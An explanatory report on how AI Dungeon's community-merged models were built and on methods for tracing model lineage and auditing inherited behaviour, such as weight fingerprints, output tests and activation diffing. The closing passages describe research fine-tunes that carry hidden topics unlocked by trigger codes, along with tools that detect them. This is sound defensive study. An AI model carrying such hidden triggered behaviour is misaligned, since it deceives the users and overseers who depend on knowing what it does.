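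According to *MythoMax L2 13b*, Gryphe made MythoMax by merging two models, MythoLogic-L2 and Huginn, to combine MythoLogic's understanding of what the user writes with Huginn's skill at writing replies. A model's weights are stored in separate arrays called tensors. Gryphe set a different mixing ratio for each of MythoMax's 363 tensors, so no single percentage describes how much of Huginn is in the model.

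Gryphe links to the exact version of Huginn, and the same version appears in Tiefighter's ancestry, so the two merges that AI Dungeon's free players could choose from in 2024 shared an ancestor. If both overused the same phrase, a player might have assumed that all AI models do, but the repetition could have come from Huginn or from their shared Llama 2 base.

Shortly after Tiefighter's release, Latitude's *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* announced that MythoMax would replace Griffin as the default. More than 80 percent of player survey respondents preferred MythoMax and Tiefighter as their free models. Six times as many players were using MythoMax or Tiefighter as Griffin, and in preference tests players chose MythoMax's replies 50 percent more often than Griffin's. Latitude automatically moved most free players to MythoMax, except those who had selected Griffin in the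 previous week.

These are good reasons to adopt a model, and the players seem to have been right that it wrote better. But after the switch, many people were using a hobbyist's merge they had not chosen. The tests measured only which reply people preferred, so they would not reveal a habit that players enjoyed or one that appeared only in rare situations.

Latitude's *About our Basic AI Models* introduces MythoMax as a model "specifically fine-tuned for roleplaying" and Tiefighter as an open-source variant of Llama 2 13B, but doesn't mention that they are merges or what went into them. Latitude kept the names the hobbyists had given the models, so a player could search for "Tiefighter" and find all 29 lines.

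Latitude's own model names did not reliably identify the base model. In 2021, according to Aurora, Griffin was a fine-tune of GPT-3. By 2024, Latitude was using the name for a model built on GPT-J, a much smaller open model by the research group EleutherAI. Comparing Griffin's stories from those two years would therefore have meant comparing different base models.

### From a documented lineage to a given output

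Tiefighter's lineage includes Spring Dragon's weights, but that doesn't establish that any sentence in a 2024 adventure came from Spring Dragon, the NSFW adapter, or any other ingredient. Nobody appears to have published a test that ties an AI Dungeon output from that period to a particular component of MythoMax or Tiefighter. The strongest evidence of this kind for the game is still Aurora's use of character names in 2021, which concerned a model that Latitude had fine-tuned itself.

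By a rough calculation, Spring Dragon's influence was small. KoboldAI lists six branches under Slerpeno and twelve under Xwin-MLewd. If every branch had an equal share, Spring Dragon would make up 1/6 × 1/12 of Xwin-MLewd, or about 1.4 percent. The real shares are unknown and surely unequal, but merging tends to weaken a habit that only one of the models has, so the Count Grey habit probably did not survive three rounds of it.

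A general tendency toward second-person adventures was more likely to be inherited, because both Spring Dragon and RetroRodeo would have contributed to it. The same is true of any tendency the role-play models on the list shared. But these are predictions based on how other models behave.

The characters' names make part of this easy to check. Someone could have Tiefighter write several thousand fantasy stories from neutral openings, count how often Count Grey or the svelks appear, and then do the same with Llama 2. Finding them would suggest they came from text_adventures.txt, though RetroRodeo's training stories would need checking for the same characters. Their absence would be weak evidence about whether the model inherited less distinctive habits. The test has to use stories the model generates, not saved AI Dungeon adventures, because longtime players know the names and may type them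 in.

Tiefighter is still available for such a test. Featherless offered it in June 2026 (*LLaMA2 13B Tiefighter*), and in August KoboldAI's compressed version for home computers had 2,918 downloads in a month.

### What AI Dungeon uses and discloses in 2026

By June 2026 both merges were gone from AI Dungeon's list of models. The list included several unmodified models from large developers such as DeepSeek and Google, and most of the rest were Latitude's own fine-tunes. The company named the base model for each fine-tune, such as Mistral NeMo for Muse and Wayfarer Small 2, and Llama 3.3 70B for Nova.

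Latitude made these fine-tunes with Gryphe Padar, apparently the Gryphe who made MythoMax. A hobbyist's methods and taste can therefore reach a product through collaboration, even if the product uses none of the hobbyist's earlier weights.

Latitude says it trained Muse and another model, Harbinger, on text written by several leading language models, but doesn't name those models. That text is a likely source of stock phrases, so the base model alone may not explain them. Latitude evidently knew about this kind of problem, because it gave both Muse and Harbinger extra training to reduce clichés.

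Two hobbyist merges remain on the list, as Madness and Fable. Latitude identifies Fable as Sao10K's Lunaris and calls it a fine-tune of Llama 3 8B. Featherless' *L3 8B Lunaris v1* (2024) describes Lunaris more exactly as a merge of five models built on Llama 3, including Meta's official chat version and a beta of Sao10K's role-play model Stheno 3.2.

According to QuantFactory's *L3 8B Stheno v3.2 GGUF*, the training data for the finished Stheno 3.2 included both ordinary and NSFW stories, which Sao10K credits to Gryphe. Lunaris contains the beta version, so it may or may not have learned from those stories. If it did, Gryphe's material reached AI Dungeon by two routes, and a habit that Fable shares with Latitude's own models could come from that material.

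A player can follow this trail with some effort after selecting Fable, but not after selecting Dynamic Small or Dynamic Large, the two options with an undisclosed mix. Latitude recommends both Dynamic options to people who want to play without comparing models, and it uses Dynamic Large for the free samples of its premium service. New players are therefore the most likely to be using a model they can't identify.

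## Tracing which models a product was built from

A company that suspects its chatbot inherited a habit can compare the chatbot's weights with those of published models, while a customer or journalist usually has only the chatbot's replies. Methods exist for tracing a model's lineage in both situations, but they are less precise with less access.

### Published records

On Hugging Face, the main records of what a model was built from are its page, called a model card, and the base-model field on that page. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that the field is optional and that nothing checks what uploaders enter. Errors can occur without dishonesty, since an uploader may forget to list one of the models in a merge or re-upload somebody else's model without its history.

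Documentation of parent models has large gaps. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. It cites an earlier survey, the Model Atlas by Horwitz and colleagues, which found no documented parent for more than 60 percent of models. Some of those models presumably have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. But Horwitz's team had to fill in missing parents by hand for the largest groups in its data, so at least some of the blanks were omissions.

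For a merge, the best record is the recipe file that its maker gave to the merging program. Anyone who has it can run the merge again and compare the result with the published model, though the two may not match exactly if the merge used DARE, which drops entries at random. But a recipe covers only one merge, and the models it lists may themselves be merges with no recipe. Even Tiefighter's makers, who tried to list every ancestor, had to guess at some versions.

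### Comparing weights

A model's weights are more reliable evidence of its origins than its model card. In September 2024, Reflection-70B was promoted as a breakthrough fine-tune until outsiders compared its weights with those of other models and, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, showed that the claims about it didn't hold up.

Such comparisons work because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, and training doesn't make their individual weights match. An investigator can treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two random lists of 500,000 numbers, a typical value is about 1/√500,000, or 0.0014. Bin Adil and Aamir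 found a cosine of 0.998 when they compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B with the original, and 0.003 when they made the comparison with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Further training makes a model less similar to its base. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.999 between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a chat model trained on another 370 million tokens, but only 0.53 for CodeLlama, which was trained on another 500 billion. Hobbyists rarely train on anywhere near 500 billion tokens, so their fine-tunes should stay very close to the base.

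On other measures, even unrelated models score much higher, so a raw score is easy to misread. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how widely the attention weights (those that relate words to one another) were spread in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Unrelated models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is well outside the usual range, but less striking than it would be for a cosine between weights. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's.

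Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights, which takes up about 15 gigabytes in full. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 neighboring weights from each large matrix. A formula selects the blocks using only the matrix's role, layer and size, so their positions are the same in any two models of the same shape. The program compares the samples with stored samples from 37 base models and combines four measures of similarity into a probability. It reports a parent at 90 percent or more and treats 50 to 90 percent as inconclusive.

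Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose developers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents for each. It ranked the right parent first every time. The highest score among 107 unrelated pairs was 66 percent, below the 90 percent threshold. These results are good, but the test was small, and 13 correct answers out of 13 are still statistically compatible with an error rate of about 20 percent.

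Two of the models examined show modelDNA's limits with merges. SOLAR-10.7B, which was left out of the 13 scored models, had been enlarged from 32 to 48 layers by its makers. modelDNA found no match for it because the program compares models layer by layer. A merge that stacks layers, such as Goliath-120b, would cause the same problem. AlphaMonarch-7B, one of the 13, descends from a chain of merges. The program placed it in the Mistral family but didn't identify it as a merge. It flags a likely merge only when the parents come from different families, and hobbyists mostly merge within one family.

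### Recovering the proportions of a merge

An investigator who can name the likely ingredients can use a separate function of modelDNA to estimate their shares. Take the earlier three-weight example, in which the base model is (1.0, 2.0, 0.0), fine-tune A is (1.4, 2.0, 0.2) and fine-tune B is (0.8, 2.6, 0.0). Suppose somebody publishes a model with the weights (1.22, 2.18, 0.14) and no recipe. Its difference from the base is (0.22, 0.18, 0.14), and the investigator looks for shares a and b such that

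a × (0.4, 0, 0.2) + b × (−0.2, 0.6, 0) = (0.22, 0.18, 0.14)

The third weight gives 0.2a = 0.14, so a is 0.7. The second gives 0.6b = 0.18, so b is 0.3. Both values match the first weight, since 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.22. The model is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, with no share from the base.

Real merges don't fit perfectly, because of rounding, further training, or methods such as TIES and DARE that alter individual weights. The program therefore uses least squares, which finds the shares that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If further training had moved the first weight from 1.22 to 1.25, the best fit would be 0.76 for A, 0.30 for B and −0.06 for the base. One altered weight out of three causes a noticeable error, but with about half a million sampled weights per matrix type, unrelated errors mostly cancel.

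Bin Adil and Aamir require the shares, including the base's, to add up to 1, which lets the program work with differences from the base instead of the full weights. The full weights of two fine-tunes are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, so a direct fit couldn't reliably distinguish them. Their differences from the base usually point in unrelated directions, which makes the shares much easier to separate.

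They checked the method on merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B is a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes whose proportions change from layer to layer. In the attention layers, the recovered shares followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999 and were never off by more than 0.048. Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three models:

| Ingredient of Monarch-7B | Published share | Recovered share |
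|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second model | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third model | 0.30 | 0.291 |

These shares are nearly right, but the program labeled Monarch-7B "ambiguous" rather than a merge. It labels a model a merge only if mixing several parents removes at least 30 percent of the error left by the best single parent. The figure was 78 percent for NeuralPipe but only 22 percent for Monarch, partly because DARE's random dropping adds so much noise. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25 percent by chance, so a lower threshold would produce false alarms.

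The answer also depends on the list of candidates. In the toy example, an investigator who doesn't know about B and fits only A and the base gets 58 percent A and 42 percent base, which looks like a recipe but is wrong. Something similar happened with AlphaMonarch, a descendant of Monarch. The program gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When the list contained Monarch's ingredients but not Monarch itself, the program gave one of them 0.44, although it did not classify the result as a merge.

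Tiefighter would be a hard case because some of its ancestors are unknown and its smallest ingredients would be hard to detect. Spring Dragon's estimated share of Tiefighter's main component, about 1.4 percent, is barely larger than the biggest error for Monarch, 1.1 percentage points. The method could probably confirm a main ingredient but not a small remnant of an older one.

### Descent and imitation

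Two models can behave alike because one contains the other's weights or because one learned from the other's text. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a weight comparison that distinguishes the two cases, even if someone has shuffled the units inside a layer to disguise the model's origin. Shuffling doesn't change the model's output as long as the matrices on both sides are changed to match, but it moves the weights to different positions, so a direct comparison fails.

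Their method looks at pairs of matrices. In each block of a typical language model, one matrix, W_in, expands the list of numbers passing through and another, W_out, shrinks it back to its original length. They multiply the two:

M = W_out W_in

If a permutation matrix P shuffles the units between W_in and W_out, the product becomes (W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in). Pᵀ undoes P, so this equals W_out W_in, and the disguise does not change M.

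The next step removes what all trained models of this design have in common. Training gives M a characteristic pattern along its diagonal, even in models with separate origins. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal entries from each of them:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of those entries, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The lineage score is the cosine between the two models' R matrices, averaged over all blocks.

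Compared with Llama 2 7B, its official chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336. Seven models with the same design but trained separately scored 0.0004 or less. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units in fine-tunes from four model families, their score didn't change, while direct cosine similarity fell by more than 93 percent.

To test imitation, researchers trained small models from fresh random weights to copy another model's outputs. The copies scored about 0.002 against the original, no higher than unrelated models. They weren't very close copies, since their predictions agreed with the original's only 1.4 percentage points more often than an independently trained model's did. But a closer copy should also score near zero if it starts from fresh weights.

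The score is less useful for identifying which models went into a merge. Thakur and Khoury mixed pairs of small, unrelated networks in different proportions, and each network's score against the mixture rose steadily with its share. Community merges usually combine models with the same base, so even a fine-tune that isn't in the merge would score high. If Vicuna scores 0.996 against plain Llama 2, a merge of other Llama 2 fine-tunes would probably score almost as high against Vicuna. The method can confirm that a product descends from Llama 2, but it probably can't identify which hobbyist's version the product contains. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first.

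### Comparing how models process text

Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, compares how two models process the same 200 prompts. Each layer of a model changes the list of numbers that represents the text. For each layer and prompt, TrFP measures the size of the change relative to the list, how much that relative size differs from the previous layer's, and how far the list has moved from its starting point. The similarity score is the average cosine between the two models' measurements, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as evidence that the models are related.

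In a test on 56 models from seven families, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. An older method called REEF, which compares the models' internal numbers more directly, classified all the unrelated pairs as related. Models that learn from similar text apparently represent it in similar ways, even if they share no weights.

Tang and colleagues also compared a merge, EvoLLM-JP-7B, with its three known parents. The scores were 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81, all well above the threshold. They did not compare the merge with any other fine-tune of the same base, and their main test counted every model in a family as related. TrFP can therefore link a merge to its family, but the experiment doesn't show that it can identify the parents.

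Hobbyists merge Stable Diffusion checkpoints with the same arithmetic, so least squares should in principle recover each checkpoint's share of a merge there too. Thakur and Khoury tested their score on small image classifiers, where descendants scored 0.695 or more and unrelated models scored 0.004 or less. Neither they nor Bin Adil and Aamir tested an image generator.

### A statistical test without the weights

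An outsider investigating a closed product has to work from its outputs. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that language models remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier on. The name comes from the palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible beneath the new. The test has five steps:

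1. Take a random sample of passages from the base model's training data and note when the base model saw each one.
2. Measure how probable the product's model finds each passage.
3. Adjust for how predictable each passage is in general, using an unrelated model.
4. Rank the passages by training order and by adjusted probability, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Calculate how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong. This is the p-value.

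For n passages, if d is the difference between a passage's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose the base model saw five passages in order, and the product's model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by 1 from the passage's place in the original order, and the other matches, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five passages have 120 possible orders, and eight of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more. The p-value is therefore 8/120, or about 0.07, which is weak evidence.

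Real correlations are much smaller, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With n passages, chance correlations typically have a size of about 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore about what chance would produce with 10,000 passages, but ten times what it would produce with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo, including some models made by averaging several fine-tunes. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The three weakest results for Pythia came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

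The main strength of this test is that shared training data doesn't produce a false match. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so a separately trained model should not favor the passages that came late in another model's training, even if it was trained on the same ones. The test can also expose errors in official records. It strongly suggests that one widely used model, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its name and documentation.

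Many products return text but no probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues simulated this by estimating the probabilities from the words a model predicted, and still got low p-values. If the investigator can't send prompts and has only text the product has written, the simplest version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version needs only a few hundred, but it requires retraining the last part of the base model several times, with the data in a different order each time.

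The biggest obstacle for outsiders is that the test requires the training data and its order. These are available for Pythia and OLMo, but for most base models only the developer could run the test. It also identifies only the base model, not the hobbyist's fine-tune of it. A hobbyist who recorded the order of the fine-tuning data could in principle apply the same test to the fine-tune, but Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't try this.

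### Which model came first

If two models are related, an investigator may still need to know which one descends from the other. Ogawa and colleagues infer this from how well each model predicts examples of different tasks. A fine-tune normally keeps what its parent learned and adds something. For each pair of models, they calculate how much better the possible child predicts each task than the possible parent does. The score is

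s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

where δ₁ is the largest improvement, δ₂ is the second largest and δ_min is the lowest value, which may be negative. Suppose the differences are 0 for mathematics, 0.9 for translation and 0 for summaries. The score is 0.9, which fits a child with one extra round of training, in translation. With parent and child reversed, the differences are 0, −0.9 and 0, and the score is −0.9.

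Ogawa and colleagues tested their main method on trees of seven or nine models that they had built themselves. It found the right parent 74 percent of the time when it could use the actual training examples, and 56 percent of the time with other examples of the same tasks. Guessing would succeed about 17 percent of the time in a seven-model tree. The method requires a list of all the tasks and every model in the tree. It also gives each model only one parent, so Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges.

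### Searching for several parents

An investigator often has a long list of possible parents. Testing each one separately causes false alarms to accumulate. If each test has a 5 percent chance of accusing an unrelated model, and the errors are independent, then 50 tests have a 92 percent chance of accusing at least one. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, test the candidates together:

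1. Give the product and every candidate the same prompts, which are unfinished sentences, and record the next token each one chooses.
2. Calculate how far each candidate's choices are from the product's.
3. Find the candidate that stands out most as being close to the product.
4. Shuffle the distances among the candidates for each prompt, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often some candidate stands out as much by chance.
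5. If this happens in no more than 5 percent of the shuffles, move the candidate to the list of likely ancestors and return to step 3 with those that remain. Otherwise stop.

The procedure may list several models or none. Qiu and colleagues tested it on published models with up to 3 billion weights. When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both 96 percent of the time and listed 2.1 models on average.

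The test suits merges in one respect, because it continues to check for other ancestors after finding one parent. But the two ancestors in the main experiments were a parent and a grandparent in a chain of fine-tunes, not two models that were merged. The test may also single out a close relative that isn't an ancestor if the true parent is missing from the list of candidates.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *TokenPrint* that comparing outputs can easily give misleading results when models are related or were trained on similar data. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts and compared the 20 tokens each model considered most likely to come next. They then subtracted the overlap that unrelated prompts would produce.

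| Relationship between the two models | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
| Fine-tune and its documented base | 0.33 |
| Same developer, next generation | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data thus looked as closely related as a fine-tune and its base. Both averages come from just three pairs, but further tests on models from other organizations also found high similarity when the training data was the same. Two community models trained on the same role-play logs might therefore look as if one was built from the other, although Wu and colleagues compared models that shared all their original training data, which is a much stronger link.

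They also tried to identify the bases of five models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. The true base was among the top two candidates in all five cases but came first in only one. A ranking always has a top candidate, even if none is right, and when they removed the true base from the list, a relative from the same developer came first every time.

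### Tracing a model by its wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a product was built from a suspected source model by checking whether it gives the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Scholars similarly work out which medieval manuscript was copied from which by looking for shared variants. Correct answers would reveal little, because many good models would give them. The test uses only questions where the source model chooses the same wrong answer by a clear margin when the options are reordered, and where few unrelated models choose that answer. The researchers then put these questions to the product and count how often its answers match the source's.

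In one demonstration with Qwen2.5 7B as the source model, its chat version matched the source's choice on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 21. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, the chat version matched the source on 39 and the unrelated model on 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 published models. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unrelated pairs as related, it detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs. In another test, with 91 versions of models running under different deployment settings, it detected 93.5 percent. These are strong results for a method that needs only text from the product, although the investigator still needs fuller access to the suspected source.

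A 1 percent false-alarm rate is too high for a blind search, because checking a product against 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. The method is better suited to testing a specific suspicion, for example that a story app runs on a particular hobbyist's merge.

### System prompts, filters and small merge shares

System prompts and output filters do not change a model's weights, so they do not affect a weight comparison. They can interfere with tests that use a product's replies. A model told to stay in character as a pirate, for example, may not continue a raw passage or choose between four answers. Stemma counts any reply without a recognizable choice as a mismatch, so a strict prompt or filter could make a true descendant look unrelated. Some apps also switch between models, so the replies come from more than one.

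A merge with 5 percent of one model and 95 percent of others will probably choose the same next word as the larger ingredients almost every time, so tests based on replies have little trace of the smaller model to detect. In the table, "likely" marks inferences from how the methods work, and the other entries are test results.

| Method | What the investigator needs | System prompt or filter | Small share in a merge |
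|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Weights | No effect | Likely to miss shares near 1% |
| Thakur and Khoury's score | Weights | No effect | Likely too coarse if all the ingredients share a base |
| TrFP | The model's internal numbers | No effect if the investigator runs the model without them | Likely to find the family but not the ingredient |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' test | Probabilities or very many replies, and the training order | Likely to weaken or block it | Likely to find the base but not the ingredient |
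| Qiu and colleagues' test | The next token for thousands of prompts | Likely to weaken it | Likely to miss it |
| TokenPrint | The most likely next tokens | Likely to weaken it | Likely to miss it |
| Stemma | Text answers | Worked across varied settings; unusable replies count as mismatches | Likely to miss it |

An outsider studying a closed product may be able to identify its base model and perhaps a dominant community fine-tune. Identifying a model that contributed less usually requires the weights, a good list of candidates, or help from the company.

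### From a model's lineage to its behavior

A product's lineage shows where a behavior could have come from, but doesn't prove that it came from there. Suppose an investigator establishes that a hobbyist's role-play model makes up 70 percent of a product, and that both describe every woman as "breathless". The base model may have the same habit, or the company may have added it in its own training.

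The recovered percentages also don't measure how much of a behavior the product inherited. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, how much of a behavior was inherited depended heavily on whether the other source model had the same behavior. Attributing a behavior to a source model requires an experiment that compares versions of the product built with and without that model.

Even if tests find no shared weights, the product could have learned "breathless" from the hobbyist's role-play model if the company trained its own model on stories the role-play model generated. In that case, modelDNA would find no trace of the role-play model in the product's weights, and Thakur and Khoury's score would be close to zero if the two models had different bases.

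## Testing a model for inherited behavior

A company usually has the separate parts of its product, so it can build versions with and without each part before shipping and compare how they behave. This comparison shows how often a known problem occurs and which part introduces it. If the company's records of those parts are incomplete, fingerprints may help fill the gaps. Tools that look inside the model sometimes find problems nobody thought to test for, but they also make mistakes.

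### Comparing the layers

A company building a portrait app from an open image model, a LoRA for lighting and a LoRA for skin detail can test the combination with neutral prompts, such as "a portrait of a woman at work", that vary only the person's gender, age or ethnicity. Dinkar and colleagues built 1,496 prompts from templates, with equal numbers for men, women and non-binary people. Their raters judged the non-binary people in the pictures to be younger and more sexualized, which a test limited to "man" and "woman" would have missed.

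The company gives the same prompts, with the same settings and starting noise, to every version of the model. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Version | Sexualized pictures of women | Sexualized pictures of men |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 1% |
| Base model with lighting LoRA | 5% | 1% |
| Base model with skin-detail LoRA | 10% | 1% |
| Base model with both LoRAs merged in | 10% | 1% |
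| Full product, filter off | 17% | 2% |
| Full product, filter on | 2% | 1% |

The rate for women jumps at two steps. The skin-detail LoRA raises it from 4 to 10 percent, an increase the product inherits from the community layer. The rise from 10 to 17 percent appears only when the full product adds the company's own prompts, so replacing the LoRA wouldn't fix it. A test of the finished app alone would miss both causes, and the app looks nearly harmless with the filter on because the filter blocks about 15 of every 100 portraits of women and 1 of every 100 portraits of men.

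Testing the components separately isn't enough, because a merge can behave worse than any of its components, as some of Hammoud and colleagues' merges did. If that happens, the company can remake the merge several times, leaving out a different component each time.

For a text model, the company should test each version with and without its system prompt, which can hide a behavior or bring it out. The test prompts should also cover the subject each component was trained on, because narrow harmful behavior can remain after a merge removes broad misalignment.

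### How many outputs to test

A model can produce no bad outputs in a test and still produce some in use. If the true rate of bad outputs is p, the chance of getting n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 percent and 300 outputs, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 300 clean outputs can't confidently rule out a true rate near 1 percent. At that rate, an app that makes 100,000 pictures a day would produce about 1,000 bad ones daily. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean outputs.

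Comparing two versions takes a different calculation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

outputs. For 4 and 10 percent, that is 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.09) / 0.0036, or 280. Telling 4 percent from 5 percent would take about 6,700 outputs per version, so the company in the example shouldn't blame the lighting LoRA for its extra point.

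The outputs should come from many different prompts, since 280 pictures of a woman at work show little about women in other settings. Using the same starting noise for both versions also helps, because it lets the company compare the pictures in pairs. Suppose that in 20 of 280 pairs only the LoRA's picture is sexualized, and in 3 pairs only the base model's is. If the LoRA made no difference, each of those 23 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that the LoRA's picture would be the sexualized one in at least 20 of them would be about 1 in 4,096.

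False alarms accumulate over many comparisons, as they do in a search through many possible parent models. With 20 comparisons, dividing the 5 percent risk by 20 for each one keeps the overall risk of a false alarm within 5 percent, but it raises the sample needed to tell a 4 percent rate from a 10 percent rate to about 530.

### Scoring the outputs

A person or program has to decide which outputs count as bad. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured bias by classifying the people in the pictures. Some used human raters. Others used CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a description, FairFace, which labels faces, or BLIP, which answers questions about a picture. One paper found that a version of BLIP failed to classify gender in complex pictures, such as those with several people. Another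 pointed out that appearance alone doesn't determine gender and that current classifiers fail to represent transgender people. The survey lists only two papers on gender and explicit content, so methods for scoring sexualization had received much less study than methods for counting men and women.

A nudity classifier can mistake a swimsuit for nudity, and it can miss a fully clothed person in a sexual pose. If s is the share of bad pictures it catches and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, then

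flagged rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 4 percent of a model's pictures are harmful, for women and men alike, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them. If it also wrongly flags 8 percent of harmless pictures of women but only 2 percent of harmless pictures of men, it will flag 11.3 percent of all pictures of women and 5.5 percent of all pictures of men. The audit would show a bias that comes entirely from the classifier. Wagner and Cetinic warned of this kind of error in Civitai's ratings.

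Using the same classifier for every version removes some of the error, but not always all of it. A classifier trained on photographs may do worse on drawings, so its error rate can change when a LoRA changes the style. Similarly, a style classifier that associates smooth skin with anime may label a retouched photograph as a drawing.

The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample of pictures from each version without knowing which version made them. The sample has to include pictures the classifier passed, or it will reveal false alarms but no misses. The company can then estimate s and f for each group and solve the equation for p.

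A program that scores a model's text can count a stock phrase exactly, but it may miss a refusal that doesn't use the expected words, such as when a character in a story abruptly changes the subject. A second language model can judge such cases, but people should check a sample of its decisions.

### Letting a model look for differences

A company can also have a language model read two versions' answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this on a base model and its fine-tune:

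1. Give both models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations.
2. Have a language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
3. Group similar differences and summarize each group as a hypothesis, such as "the fine-tune gives harmful advice more often".
4. Check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

The method scores each hypothesis on frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of new prompts where the behavior appears more in one model than in the other, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis correctly predicts which model that is on those prompts. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the harmful-advice hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4 percent (17 of 500 prompts) and an accuracy of 100 percent. The method also found that the fine-tune's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496, and it found both differences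 without anyone having to suspect them in advance.

The method failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that assumed its user was a woman. Few of the prompts could have exposed that assumption, and even those rarely did. A second method that Kempf and colleagues tried also missed it. They conclude that these methods can supplement an audit but not replace one. For image models, Laria and colleagues' DriftScope makes a similar comparison.

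### Comparing activations

The tools in the rest of this section need access to a language model's weights or to its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. A company that has downloaded a community model has both.

A fine-tune's activations can reveal its purpose even on text unrelated to its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tunes and their base models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

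δ = average of [h(fine-tune) − h(base model)]

where h is the middle layer's activations. They translated δ into words in two ways. One finds the tokens that the model associates with δ. The other adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tune's activations while it writes. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

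GPT-5 then read these activation results, sent up to five prompts to both models, and guessed the purpose of the fine-tune. It identified the broad purpose of 91 percent of 33 fine-tunes. Without the activation results, it identified 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. One fine-tune it identified was a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

GPT-5 had more trouble identifying the details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the fine-tunes. The traces also faded when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data. When they added an equal amount of ordinary text, the average score never rose above 2, the score for naming the topic and little more. Broad chat training left almost no trace. The method should therefore work better on a LoRA trained only on pirate stories than on a general role-play model trained on many kinds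 of text. None of the 33 models was a merge, so a company would do better to test each component before merging.

The method doesn't require the immediate parent. In a test on two model families, comparing the fine-tune with an earlier version that had no chat training worked about as well. This helps when a model's page doesn't name its parent.

### Making a fine-tune describe itself

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tune describe what it has learned. A tester adds the adapter to the fine-tune and enters a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the model outputs a short answer.

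Researchers trained a single adapter to make a fine-tuned model name its own hidden topic. They trained it on 4,660 small fine-tunes of one base model, each with a hidden topic and a trigger. One of these brought up basketball only when a message began with a certain code. They then tested the adapter on 100 other fine-tunes without giving it the triggers. On Qwen3-4B, its answers scored an average of 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.21 when they asked the fine-tunes directly, and 1.38 when they guessed the topic from the fine-tunes' answers to 20 ordinary questions.

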